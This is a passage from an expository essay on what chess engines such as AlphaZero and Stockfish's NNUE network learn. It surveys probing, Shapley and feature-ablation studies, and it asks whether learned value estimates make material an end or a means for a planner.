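In his account, the program learned about material first and king safety second, as in the value regression. He also reports that the version from 64,000 steps gave up material for attacks that the version from 32,000 steps underestimated. The version from 128,000 steps could sometimes accept such a sacrifice, defend itself and win with the extra material. By then, whether the program gave up or took pieces depended on what would follow.

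Kramnik's agreement with the regression is useful evidence, but it is not fully independent, because he was a co-author and any grandmaster would describe a game in terms of material and king safety. He also thought the version from 64,000 steps was somewhat stronger in every respect.

He also suggested that AlphaZero learned tactics, such as short sequences that win a piece, before slower positional play. To check this, the researchers ran 1,000-game matches from sharp openings and from quiet ones. The version from 64,000 steps beat the one from 32,000 in 82.3% of the games with sharp openings and 76.6% of those with quiet ones. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, and the gap is small.

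### What the probes leave open

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probing measures correlation. A probe may detect a *confounder*, something that accompanies the feature, instead of the feature itself. For example, a probe for king safety might partly detect whether the queens are still on the board, since kings are usually safer without them. Testing the probe on new positions would not reveal the mistake if king safety and the absence of queens are also correlated in those positions.

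The usual remedy is to change one thing and observe the effect, but chess features are hard to change separately. Suppose a queen is under attack and also shields its own king from check. Moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check, so both features change. Researchers can instead alter the activations directly, as later studies of other chess networks have done. McGrath and colleagues warn that this may produce combinations of activations that never occur in play, and that the network's output may then make no sense.

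The features are also human formulas. Stockfish's score for threats, for example, combines a list of threats with a programmer's opinion of how serious each one is. If a probe predicts that score badly, AlphaZero may not represent the threats, or it may represent them but weigh them differently. Also, no value of r² is high enough to guarantee that a network contains a feature.

### Features and behaviour in Hex

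*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined probes with tests of behaviour to examine an AlphaZero-style program at 21 points in its training. The program played Hex, a simpler game, on a 9×9 board. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build an unbroken chain between their own two sides. Pieces never move, and the game can't end in a draw.

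Researchers tested nine patterns that Hex players learn. The simplest is the *bridge*, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other and connect the pieces. Because a bridge helps complete a winning chain, it is an instrumental feature, like mobility in chess.

For each pattern, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards and trained probes to detect it. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns. They counted only a probe's accuracy above this control. The behavioural tests used boards on which the program would lose unless it used the pattern correctly. In the bridge test, for instance, the opponent filled one of the two cells, and the program had to reply in the other.

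By the end of training, the program could use all seven patterns that help a player connect pieces. Its search passed the tests earlier in training than the policy head did on its own, and behaviour generally began to improve before probe results did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that a pattern appears first in the search and later in the network, because training makes the policy head imitate the search. In this account, the network learns to represent bridges because moves that used them turned out well in the search.

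Where the patterns appeared in the network also depended on how soon they mattered. Probes detected a bridge best in the final layers when it would win the game immediately, and in the middle layers when it was only useful later. Lovering and colleagues see a similar arrangement in chess, where probes detect material imbalance best in earlier layers and check best in later ones.

The other two patterns concern cells that a player should leave empty because filling them achieves nothing. The fully trained program still wasted moves on such cells in about a quarter of the tests, because a win earns the same reward however long it takes. In one position where the program was certain to win, it gave almost every move a value above 0.98, and in 49 of 100 continuations it took longer than necessary. The program may therefore fail to use a pattern it has recognised, which is why the tests for the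 other seven patterns made the result depend on the right move.

Lovering and colleagues did not test cause and effect. For instance, they did not show that the program misplays a bridge on boards where its network fails to represent one. All their tests of useful patterns also involved stopping an opponent who was about to win, so a general tendency to block might explain part of the success on them.

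### Features that human players lack

Human-defined features leave much of AlphaZero's network unexplained. In most of the plots by McGrath and colleagues, probe scores rise in the first ten layers and then level off or fall. They also grouped activations without using human labels, but could not interpret most of the groups in the later layers.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for features that no one had named. They started from AlphaZero's search, which prefers one line of play to others. For a set of such comparisons, they looked for the sparsest list of weights v that satisfied

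v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. Such a list describes something that the preferred lines have more of. The researchers call winning or drawing the "terminal goal" of every plan, and call captures and control of the board "instrumental goals". That is an assumption behind their method, which does not test whether AlphaZero would ever put a capture ahead of a win.

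The candidate features then went through two filters. The first tested whether a feature was teachable. An earlier version of AlphaZero trained on examples of the feature and had to get better at choosing the full version's moves in new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only features that were easier to reconstruct from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from its activations on human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

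Four leading grandmasters tried to learn some of the remaining features from examples. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions, and in 24 of 51 new puzzles afterwards. Schut and colleagues treat the result as a proof of concept. The group was very small, and the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves.

The longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also tests whether such lists of weights affect play. When the researchers shifted the network's activations in the direction of a known strategic theme, the policy head solved more puzzles on that theme. This is evidence of a causal effect on the choice of move, but the experiment did not measure the value head.

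One of the new features involves a queen sacrifice. White first attacks with a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn near the king. In one continuation, White then gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points of material for six. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn has advanced, and would lose if it were still on its original square. A formula that only counts pieces gives both positions the same score.

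From examples like this, Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than human players do and more to space and active pieces. This is compatible with the conventional piece values from the regression, because those values are averages over many positions. A queen can be worth about nine pawns on average even if AlphaZero would give it up in a particular position.

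## What does Stockfish's network weigh, and do the features matter to its play?

Stockfish 14.1 contained both the old hand-written evaluation and the NNUE network, so researchers could compare the two on the same positions. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) did this in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, using 100,000 positions from a collection that Leela had generated.

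The hand-written evaluation adds up 13 scores, including material, mobility, king safety and *passed pawns*, which rewards pawns with a clear path to promotion. Because material is a poor guide to the result in some endings, a score called *winnable* shrinks the total in those that are hard to win even with extra pieces, such as a queen against a rook.

Pálsson and Björnsson first estimated piece values by predicting each evaluation from the differences in piece counts, a method McGrath and colleagues had applied to AlphaZero. Both sets of values were close to the customary ones, with NNUE's slightly lower and the hand-written evaluation's slightly higher, especially for the queen. In both, the pieces other than pawns were worth fewer pawns as the game went on, perhaps because a single extra pawn often decides an endgame.

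*Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) reports how well a weighted sum of the 13 human feature scores predicts each evaluation. The r² is 0.999 for the hand-written evaluation, which is itself such a sum, and 0.497 for NNUE. The weighted sum therefore leaves about half of the variation in NNUE's output unexplained. The network may use features that are missing from the list, or it may combine the listed ones in ways that a sum can't express. For example, an exposed king is more dangerous when the opponent still has a queen.

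### Dividing the credit among features

Features like material and mobility overlap, so the weights in such a sum don't show how much each feature contributes. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide the credit by adding the features one at a time in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average increase in r² when it is added.

Suppose material alone gives an r² of 0.40, mobility alone gives 0.20, and the two together give 0.45. If material comes first, it gets 0.40 and mobility gets the remaining 0.05. If mobility comes first, it gets 0.20 and material gets 0.25. The averages are 0.325 for material and 0.125 for mobility, which add up to 0.45. Thirteen features can be ordered in more than six billion ways, so Pálsson and Björnsson used a random sample of orders.

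| Feature | NNUE | Hand-written evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The other five scores, which reward well-placed pieces of each type, contribute less than 0.01 each.

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that NNUE puts less weight on material than the hand-written evaluation does. But nearly all the human features explain less of NNUE's output than of the hand-written evaluation's. The 13 features' Shapley values add up to 1.00 for the hand-written evaluation and 0.75 for NNUE, and material makes up 57% of the first total and 55% of the second. Material is therefore about as dominant among these features in the network as it was in the formula. The exact sizes should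 be treated with some caution, because Shapley values should add up to the r² of the full sum, and NNUE's total of 0.75 doesn't match its r² of 0.497. Pálsson and Björnsson don't explain the discrepancy.

The small Shapley values for mobility and king safety are also easy to misread, because they measure how much of the variation across the whole collection each feature explains. A mating attack decides the game, but it adds little to the total if it occurs in one position out of fifty. Pálsson points out that the method also misses information that doesn't favour either side. For instance, when each side has one bishop and the two stand on opposite colours, a draw becomes more likely whoever is ahead.

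### What a low weight on king safety means

King safety shows the largest relative gap in the table, with a value for NNUE less than a quarter of that for the hand-written evaluation. This does not necessarily mean that the network gives king safety little weight, because the study measured how closely the network's output follows one formula for king safety. Suppose the network computes its own estimate of the danger, which has a correlation of 0.3 with the formula. The formula then explains only 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in that estimate, however strongly the estimate affects the network's output.

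Pálsson and Björnsson compared how well Stockfish's hand-written evaluation and its neural network, NNUE, assess king safety by looking at positions where the two favoured opposite sides. The hand-written evaluation often overestimated the danger when a queen or rook could attack the king immediately. In two published examples, it favoured the attacker mainly because of king safety, while NNUE correctly gave the defender a slight advantage. NNUE was also better at assessing threats that would take several moves to carry out. In one endgame, White has two pawns to Black's one, but Black is about to promote with check and win. Without any search, NNUE's score favoured Black, while the hand-written score did not.

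These examples make it likely that the network measures king safety better than the formula does, but they come from a manual inspection, with no count of how often each evaluation was right. McGrath and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero's ability to detect threats came from learning to evaluate positions and choose moves at the same time. NNUE also detects threats in these examples, but it has no policy head to choose moves, so a network can learn to detect threats without one. Training on search scores may be enough, as in the example of the trapped bishop.

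Pálsson and Björnsson also trained linear probes on the network's input and on the activations after its first layer. Every feature they tested was easier to read after the first layer, so training had made them more accessible. The r² for the winnable feature more than quadrupled, while the r² for space hardly changed. Material was the easiest feature to read at every stage of the game, and king safety and threats were the hardest. Winnable and passed pawns became easier to read as pieces left the board, which is when those features matter most.

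### Hiding a feature during training

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) tested whether features matter to the engine's play by hiding them from the network during training. This test is more direct than a probe or a regression, neither of which can establish that a feature matters to play.

They trained several versions of the Stockfish 15.1 network from scratch. For each one, the training program skipped every position with a particular feature and drew others instead, so the amount of training stayed the same. Each altered network then played 9,000 games against a normally trained one, 3,000 at each of three search depths. The table gives the loss of strength in Elo points, the standard chess rating scale.

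| Hidden positions | Win rate | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 48.6% | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 |

The pawn pattern was a control, chosen because it should not affect the evaluation. Its loss is indistinguishable from zero, since the margins of error are between three and four points. The ranking mostly agrees with chess books, which rate a pair of bishops well above a pair of knights because two bishops cover squares of both colours.

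Hiding a feature also changed the piece values. The network trained without lone bishop pairs undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without lone knight pairs overvalued the second knight. The network trained without positions where only one side had a queen valued a queen about half a pawn less than normal.

That last effect is surprisingly small, given that the single-weight model learns nothing about material from positions where material is equal. NNUE probably learned about queens from other positions that stayed in the training data, such as those with two queens against one and those where a side was about to lose its queen and already had a low score. The loss of 31.6 points therefore measures what the hidden examples added to what the network learned about queens. An engine trained without any information about a queen's value would presumably lose far more.

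### Readable and used

With the altered networks, Pálsson and Björnsson could check whether a feature that is easy to read from the network is also important to its play. They trained three kinds of probe on a million positions from online games: a linear probe, a set of decision trees and a small neural network. The probes read the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well from the normal network, but the engine lost about twice as many points when the bishop pair was hidden as when the knight pair was.

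Across the six features, the correlation between a probe's accuracy and the Elo loss was 0.69 for linear probes and 0.73 for neural ones. The drop in a probe's accuracy from the normal network to the one trained without the feature was a better guide to the feature's importance. Its correlation with the Elo loss was 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for neural ones. Subtracting the accuracy for an untrained network, as earlier studies had done, did not help.

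With only six features, the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.69 runs from about −0.3 to 0.96, and the interval for 0.92 runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. The bishop and knight pairs are better evidence that accuracy can mislead, because the difference in their importance is well outside the margins of error.

A linear probe can fail even when the information is there. In another experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and rebuild the board from them. As training continued, the linear probe became worse at detecting from those numbers whether White had a queen. The numbers must still have contained the answer, because the network rebuilt the boards almost perfectly and the neural probe could still detect the queen. The information had changed into a form that a weighted sum could not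 recover, and the same may have happened to the features that seemed to fade in AlphaZero's later layers.

Hiding the positions that contain a feature also hides whatever else the network could learn from them, such as how a queen compares with two rooks. Pálsson and Björnsson trained only one network per feature, so their margins of error reflect luck in the games but not chance differences between training runs. The method also works only for features that are absent from most positions. Every position has some degree of mobility and king safety, so the method can't remove them, and their importance to Stockfish's play remains unmeasured.

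Researchers can avoid retraining by changing activations inside a trained network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) switched off single features they had found in Leela's network and measured how the probability of a move changed. This tests whether the network uses a feature to choose moves, but not whether its value head uses that feature.

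### What one piece is worth in one position

Taking a piece off the board and evaluating the position again gives a direct measure of what that piece contributes. Tang and colleagues define the value of a piece x in a position P as

v(x) = E(P) − E(P without x),

where E is Stockfish 17's evaluation after a search. They calculated about 12 million such values from grandmaster games and trained a separate network to predict them.

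This network values a black bishop on g7 at 453 centipawns in one position, because White's pawns block its diagonal, and at 950 in another, because it supports an attack. A simpler model that uses only the piece's type, colour and square gives 539 both times. The full model's predictions differ from Stockfish's figures by about 65 centipawns on average, so ordinary error is unlikely to explain the gap of nearly 500 between the two bishop values.

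A table of piece values would count each bishop as three pawns. But v(x) also includes a bishop's mobility, its threats and the protection it gives to other pieces, because removing the bishop removes all of these. Tang and colleagues note as a weakness that the definition removes pieces one at a time, although the loss of one piece can change what the others are worth.

With the pawn set to 1, typical values were 3.29 for a knight, 3.54 for a bishop, 3.77 for a rook and 5.14 for a queen. The figures for the rook and the queen are far below the customary 5 and 9. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because Stockfish now ties its scores to the chance of winning. A side that loses a knight for nothing is already likely to lose the game, so losing a queen instead can't reduce its chances much further.

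Their explanation is incomplete, because multiplying every score by the same factor would leave the ratios between pieces unchanged. The flattening may instead come from training, since the targets are expected results, which can't fall below the value of a sure loss. In either case, an evaluation that tracked only the chance of winning would show this pattern, unlike a fixed table of piece values.

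### Recognising features on an unfamiliar board

Chess960 keeps most of the rules of chess but shuffles the starting squares of the pieces behind the pawns, which makes memorised openings useless. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) uses Chess960 to test a network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. The network is a transformer, the type also used in chatbots.

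They trained probes to recognise six strategic features in standard positions, including control of the centre and *knight outposts*, advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away. They applied the probes to 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labelled. With the most accurate type of probe, recognition fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% for centre control. The abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but the detailed results show drops of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points.

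Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. The evidence for this is weak, because the probes were trained only on standard positions and may have failed to carry over to Chess960 even if the network represents the features in both games. Probes trained only on Chess960 did not do consistently better, but they had very few training examples.

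Recognition also declined with depth, from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues see this as a drift away from human concepts. Given the compression experiment, the later layers may instead keep the information in a form that linear probes can't read. The accuracy of their neural probe declined too, but it was low from the start.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar network on standard chess and measured its playing strength on the website Lichess. It was rated 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in standard chess, which suggests that it played well with the shuffled pieces. But in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues think the human players on Lichess were also worse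 at Chess960, because they too rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings. Stockfish, by contrast, searches for moves in the same way in both games.

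## What would it mean for a planner to treat material as an end?

Material strongly influences the evaluations of AlphaZero's and Stockfish's networks, and Stockfish plays worse when its network has had less chance to learn what a queen is worth. Both findings would hold whether a program pursued pieces for their own sake or only because they help it win.

An example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows why behaviour alone doesn't settle the matter. The designer of a chess program once told him about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the rival program stated such a rule. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes the passage and asks what could make the remark true. He imagines several programs that would all play this way:

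- One has a rule that, in certain circumstances, makes bringing out its highest-rated piece a goal. Those circumstances usually arise early, so the program sets itself the goal of moving the queen.
- Another considers its weaker pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, so it turns to the queen too soon.
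- Another uses poor tactics to control the centre. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that an early queen move is then really the opponent's goal.

An opponent could make the same prediction about all of these programs, but only the one with the rule about its highest-rated piece represents moving the queen as a goal. Likewise, an opponent may predict an engine's moves well by assuming that it wants material, without knowing whether the engine treats material as an end or a means.

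### Three claims about material

The weakest claim is that material raises the number the search maximises. This is true of every engine described so far, but it would be true of any feature that predicts winning, so it does not show that an engine treats material as an end. A falling barometer similarly raises a forecaster's estimate of the chance of rain, even if the forecaster has no preference for low pressure.

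A stronger claim is that the program seeks material without any current calculation that it leads to a win. When a search stops at a leaf where White is a rook up, the network returns a high number, and nothing in the program works out how the rook will help to force checkmate. Training established the link between material and winning earlier, over many games. Cummins describes a similar difference in repair work. A novice knows that an unplugged appliance won't start and reasons from this to checking the plug. An expert just follows the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug." The expert is faster and makes different mistakes, but checking the plug is still a means of getting the appliance to work. The claim is only true of a chess network to a degree, because AlphaZero's layers also compute some immediate consequences, such as a threat of mate.

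In the fullest sense, treating material as an end means that the program would still seek material if material stopped helping it to win. Given two positions with the same chance of winning, such a program would prefer the one where it has an extra rook.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates the difference between means and ends with a shopping trip. People usually don't drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know that the chocolate is gone. Someone who doesn't know will still make the trip, but that doesn't show that they value driving for its own sake. Similarly, a program that keeps taking useless pieces may lack the information that they are useless. It could get that information from the position, from the lines it searches or from new training games, and much of the disagreement about means and ends is about which of these sources should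 count.

### Three tests

The *usefulness test* removes the benefit of material and checks whether the program still pursues it. If the program stops, material was a means. If it continues, material may be an end, or the program may not have detected the change. A frozen network trained on ordinary chess would still score extra pieces highly in give-away chess, simply because it had no information about the new rules. This is expected because, as *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* explains, a learned value function compresses a huge amount of information about one particular reward, so it doesn't adapt when the reward changes. A fairer version of the test keeps the rules of chess and uses positions where anyone who understands the board can see that the extra material is useless. One example is a *fortress*, a position in which the side with less material cannot be beaten if it defends correctly.

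The *choice test* makes the program choose between the feature and a certain win, such as between a move that takes a free queen and one that gives checkmate. An engine whose search reaches the mate will play it. This shows only that winning outranks material. The engine could still treat material as an end, just as a miser who hands over his purse to save his life may still love money for its own sake.

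A more revealing version of the test compares two moves that lead to the same certain result with different amounts of material. If both moves force mate in five, AlphaZero and Stockfish each give them the same score, whether White finishes a queen ahead or a queen behind. Two certain draws also get equal scores, apart from Stockfish's random unit. AlphaZero's policy head might still send more visits to a capture, but the final scores don't favor it. Once a line of search has reached the end of the game, material doesn't affect its score. If these programs treat material as an end at all, they do so only where the search has stopped short of the result. We therefore learn more from this test about the search than about the network, which doesn't score finished games.

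The *retraining test* retrains the program on games in which material doesn't help and checks whether its preference for material disappears. A program trained on results should lose the preference, as the single-weight model would. There is disagreement about what that would prove. Retraining shows what keeps a preference in place, which may differ from how the preference affects the program's choices while the program still has it.

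### The case that learned values become ends

During a search, the number at the leaf is the program's final standard. The program chooses 0.85 over 0.10 without consulting the training games that justified these numbers, and it has no other measure of success in an unfinished game. On this view, the program pursues whatever reliably raises the number.

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes works this idea out in detail in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021). He describes a planner called DEDRA, short for "desire-driven agent", and a demon that edits its desires. DEDRA starts with no desires. The demon can see the reward, and whenever DEDRA desires something more strongly than the reward justifies, the demon adjusts the desire to reduce the mismatch. The desires correspond to the learned value function in reinforcement learning, and the demon corresponds to the training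 procedure. The system as a whole maximises reward, but DEDRA, the part that makes the plans, pursues whatever it currently desires.

This account challenges the retraining test. A desire is still a desire even if the demon could remove it. Byrnes points out that his own brain could change his taste in ice cream, which he wouldn't mind, or make him gradually stop loving his children, which he would mind very much. That possibility doesn't turn his love for them into a means. In a comment on *Reward is not enough*, another of his posts, he writes that the reward an agent's model currently predicts is "basically a utility function", meaning a scale on which the agent ranks outcomes. A separate subroutine edits the model. *Human preferences as RL critic values* puts a similar view to practical use, proposing that people could read and edit a system's values, and therefore its goals, in its *critic*,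 the part that estimates value.

Byrnes also calls one reason an early desire might persist "finders keepers". The demon acts only when a prediction is wrong. A child learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards, and later learns that certain brain signals predict them too. By then the rewards are no longer a surprise, so the child doesn't start to want the brain signals. Material gained its large weight early in AlphaZero's training, and by this reasoning it would keep that weight wherever it already predicted results well, even if the network later learned a feature closer to the real cause of winning. It is unclear how much this matters in chess, because material leaves many results unexplained and training keeps correcting those errors.

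One of Byrnes's assumptions limits how far his argument applies to chess. His agent can learn about reward only by receiving it, and cannot compute the true reward for a hypothetical situation. A chess engine can compute it whenever a line of search reaches checkmate. An engine therefore resembles DEDRA only in lines that end before the game is over. Nearly all lines do so in the opening, but very few may in a simple endgame.

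Turner (2022) takes a related view in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward "chisels" habits of thought into a program during training, and that the trained program does not, in general, pursue reward. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting away trash, the robot learns routines for recognising and collecting trash, but need not learn to seek the reward. Turner expects trained agents to pursue some "historical correlate of reward", and material is an obvious candidate in chess.

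There are two difficulties in applying this to AlphaZero. First, Turner says in a note added in 2023 that the post addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. AlphaZero does plan, although Turner also writes that he thinks the main lessons hold more widely. Second, Turner argues that training for reward equally favours anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training task is the only red object, a program that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks the goal. Material doesn't always accompany reward, because the side with more pieces sometimes loses. Checkmate fits the argument much better, because it comes with the reward every time a game is played out to a win. Training therefore cannot separate a program that pursues checkmate from one that pursues the +1.

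AlphaZero is a hard case because its search combines learned estimates with the results of finished games. If every line in the search reached the end of a game, AlphaZero would be choosing moves by whether they win. But in an ordinary middlegame, nearly every value comes from the network, and a program can learn those values from wins even if winning is not what guides each choice. The opposing argument is that the network stores conclusions a longer search would have reached anyway. With unlimited search, actual results would replace all the network's estimates, and its errors would no longer matter.

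### The case that they remain forecasts

The network's output estimates the result of the game, so a search that maximises it chooses the move with the best estimated prospects. Material counts only as evidence about those prospects. Sutton and Barto's textbook fits this view, since it treats values as predictions of reward.

faul sname's 2023 post *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer?* discusses AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind built before AlphaZero. It describes the value network as an "expected utility estimator", where utility is the chance of winning. Estimating that utility doesn't add a second goal. The post calls the policy network an "adaptation executor", which matches patterns without particularly trying to achieve anything. faul sname was surprised that adding the policy network to the value network and search made AlphaGo play much better.

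A reply to faul sname explains part of this. Besides narrowing the search, the policy network in AlphaGo's successors learns which moves are worth examining, and these aren't always the moves most likely to win. A type of sacrifice that usually fails but is occasionally brilliant is worth examining each time. So a learned tendency to capture pieces could be in the policy head rather than the value head, as a habit about which moves to examine. That habit can still make the program miss a win if it keeps the search away from the winning move.

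A commentary on AlphaGo from the Future of Life Institute argues from the program's moves instead of its parts. It grants that AlphaGo computes its moves in some particular way, but maintains that no account of the computation lets anyone predict the next move in a way that systematically departs from a simpler explanation: "that output happened because it will lead to a winning board later". Anyone who could predict such a departure would have found an "instrumental inefficiency", a regular way in which the program fails to do what would win. This suggests a test for chess engines. Material would look like an end if, in some identifiable kind of position, we could predict an engine's moves better by assuming that it seeks material than by assuming that it seeks to win. Dennett's rival program has an instrumental inefficiency, because a competitor could foresee its premature queen moves.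 The test is harder to apply to a program stronger than any human, because people can't tell which moves would have won and may therefore miss departures.

The definitions used in reinforcement learning can also seem to settle whether material is an end. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, notes that reward and learned action values loosely correspond to intrinsic and instrumental value. Ordering an ice cream has a high action value because it leads to reward, but the reward comes only with eating it. Similarly, winning a rook can have a high action value because it helps to win the game, but the reward comes only with the win.

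Aronowitz thinks this picture is incomplete for humans, because people's values also persist in how they divide up their options. Her example is Masha, who has given up religious observance but still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch. Stockfish does something superficially similar when it selects its network's later layers by the number of pieces on the board. But Aronowitz accepts that when a designer chooses an artificial agent's categories to serve a fixed reward, the categories may merely reflect that reward. Stockfish's developers presumably sorted positions by piece count because doing so helped the engine win, so the sorting is poor evidence that the engine values pieces.

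The definition also rules out too much. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx contrasts two views of reward in human motivation. On the first view, people want only the expected reward signal, so science and love are merely instrumental. On the second, reward is the satisfaction of what people want for its own sake, which can include acquired goals such as proving a mathematical conjecture. Under the first view, no chess program could ever come to treat material as an end, whatever it did, and testing one would be pointless. So the network's output should count as a forecast only if it falls when there is evidence that material won't help.

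Cummins's account of belief makes this requirement more precise. He counts a representation as a belief only if a system can use it as a premise in reasoning and revise it in response to evidence. The estimate for a particular position roughly qualifies, because the search compares it with others and replaces it as it looks further ahead. The general rule that a rook is worth about five pawns doesn't qualify, because during a game it exists only in the network's fixed weights, and the program applies it without being able to examine it. Cummins compares this to a rubber band, which follows the rule of stretching when pulled but doesn't believe it. Training can revise the rule, but that happens outside the search.

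### A free rook and a hidden mate

An invented position illustrates both cases. White can take an undefended rook (move A) or make a quiet move that forces checkmate on the fifteenth half-move (move B). If White takes the rook, Black can eventually force a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks. The program uses minimax to search eight half-moves ahead, too shallow to reach either the mate or the draw, and its network is frozen.

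| Move | Position at the leaf | Network's estimate | Result with best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | White is a rook ahead | 0.85 | 0 (draw) |
| B | Material is level | 0.10 | +1 (win) |

The program takes the rook, which turns a winning position into a draw. It will make the same capture whenever it reaches that position, no matter how many times it has drawn this way.

Anyone who thinks that learned values become ends will see this as a clear example. The rook raised the number, the program chose its move by that number, and winning played no part in the calculation. Those who think learned values are forecasts can reply that both estimates may be perfectly good, since each may match the average result of training games that passed through similar positions. This position is an exception to both patterns, and the search didn't reveal that. On this view, the program is acting on incomplete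 information, like the driver who hasn't heard that the chocolate is gone.

The example establishes the two weaker claims about material but not the strongest. Small changes to the position bring the program closer to a real test of that claim.

Suppose the program searches to fifteen half-moves. It finds the mate, scores B as a win under the rules, and leaves the rook alone. It has passed the choice test, but the network's estimates have not changed, and the program may miss another win the next time a mate lies beyond its search depth.

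If the search depth is again eight half-moves but the perpetual check begins at once, the search sees the position repeat. Move A now scores 0 and B still scores 0.10, so the program plays B without having seen the mate. It could still take the rook, but it passes up the rook as soon as the search finds that taking it gains nothing. This is how a means should behave in the usefulness test, and it happens without any retraining.

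The case is harder if, after A, Black has no perpetual check but can set up a fortress, a defence that White cannot break. The search reaches neither a repetition nor the end of the game, so only the network's estimate could reflect that the rook is useless. If the estimate is still 0.85, the program will pursue material even though the board contains all the information needed to reject it. Ignorance could still explain the error if such fortresses were rare in training, but that explanation would be less convincing if the estimate stayed high after many training games with similar fortresses.

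These variations show a gap in the argument that leaf values turn means into ends. The leaf value is the search's final standard, but it isn't a measure of material. AlphaZero sometimes gives a higher value to the side with fewer pieces, as in the queen sacrifice that Schut and colleagues examined. Material becomes an end only if the estimate gives it more weight than its contribution to the chance of winning justifies, and that needs separate evidence.

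The forecast view has a weakness too. A frozen network cannot correct its forecasts. If it overrates an extra rook in every position of a recognisable kind, an opponent can exploit the error by leaving a rook where taking it spoils the win. This works whether the network is making a mistaken forecast or treating the rook as an end.

The distinction between means and ends may also be less sharp than the tests imply. In temporal-difference learning, mobility can gain weight because it predicts material, and material can gain weight because it predicts wins. If extra pieces stopped helping to win, training would first correct the weight of material, and might correct the weight of mobility only later. Researchers could therefore rank features by how much evidence it takes to change their weights and by how many other features depend on them.

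Samuel's checkers program is at one extreme of such a ranking, because its weight for the piece advantage was fixed no matter how many games it lost. If extra pieces had stopped helping it win, the program would have kept pursuing them however long it trained, except where its search reached the end of the game.

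## When does acting on a value estimate depart from pursuing the goal?

If a program's value function were exact, choosing moves by value would amount to playing to win. Let V*(s) be White's result when both sides play their best from position s. At White's turn, V*(s) equals the highest V* that any legal move leads to, and at Black's turn the lowest. If the program is playing White in a won position, V* is +1, so at least one move leads to another position worth +1, and the program plays such a move. Black's reply can't reduce the value, because V* already assumes the best reply. The rules on repetition and the fifty-move rule eventually end the game, and the V* of a finished game is its result. The program therefore wins without looking more than one move ahead.

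The argument holds only if s includes the history that the drawing rules depend on. It also doesn't limit how long the win takes, and real programs sometimes prolong won games unnecessarily.

In the example of the free rook and the hidden mate, a program with exact values would leave the rook alone even if it had not found the mate.

Suppose one program computes V* by searching every line to the end of the game, while another gets the same values from a network that calculates material, mobility and king safety along the way. If they break ties in the same way, they play identical games, and no opponent could tell from the moves whether either program treats material as an end. A difference could appear only in wrong estimates, in how the programs break ties, or in their internal workings.

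Real value heads instead estimate the results of the program's own play, and even exact values of that kind can favor a move that isn't the best under perfect play. Suppose the beginner for whom king, bishop and knight against king is worth only 0.5 can enter that ending, which is a forced win. Another move leads to an ending that is a draw with best play, but the beginner's usual opponents go wrong in it often enough to make it worth 0.6. Choosing the second ending gives up the forced win but improves the expected result, so a move that departs from perfect play doesn't necessarily depart from the goal.

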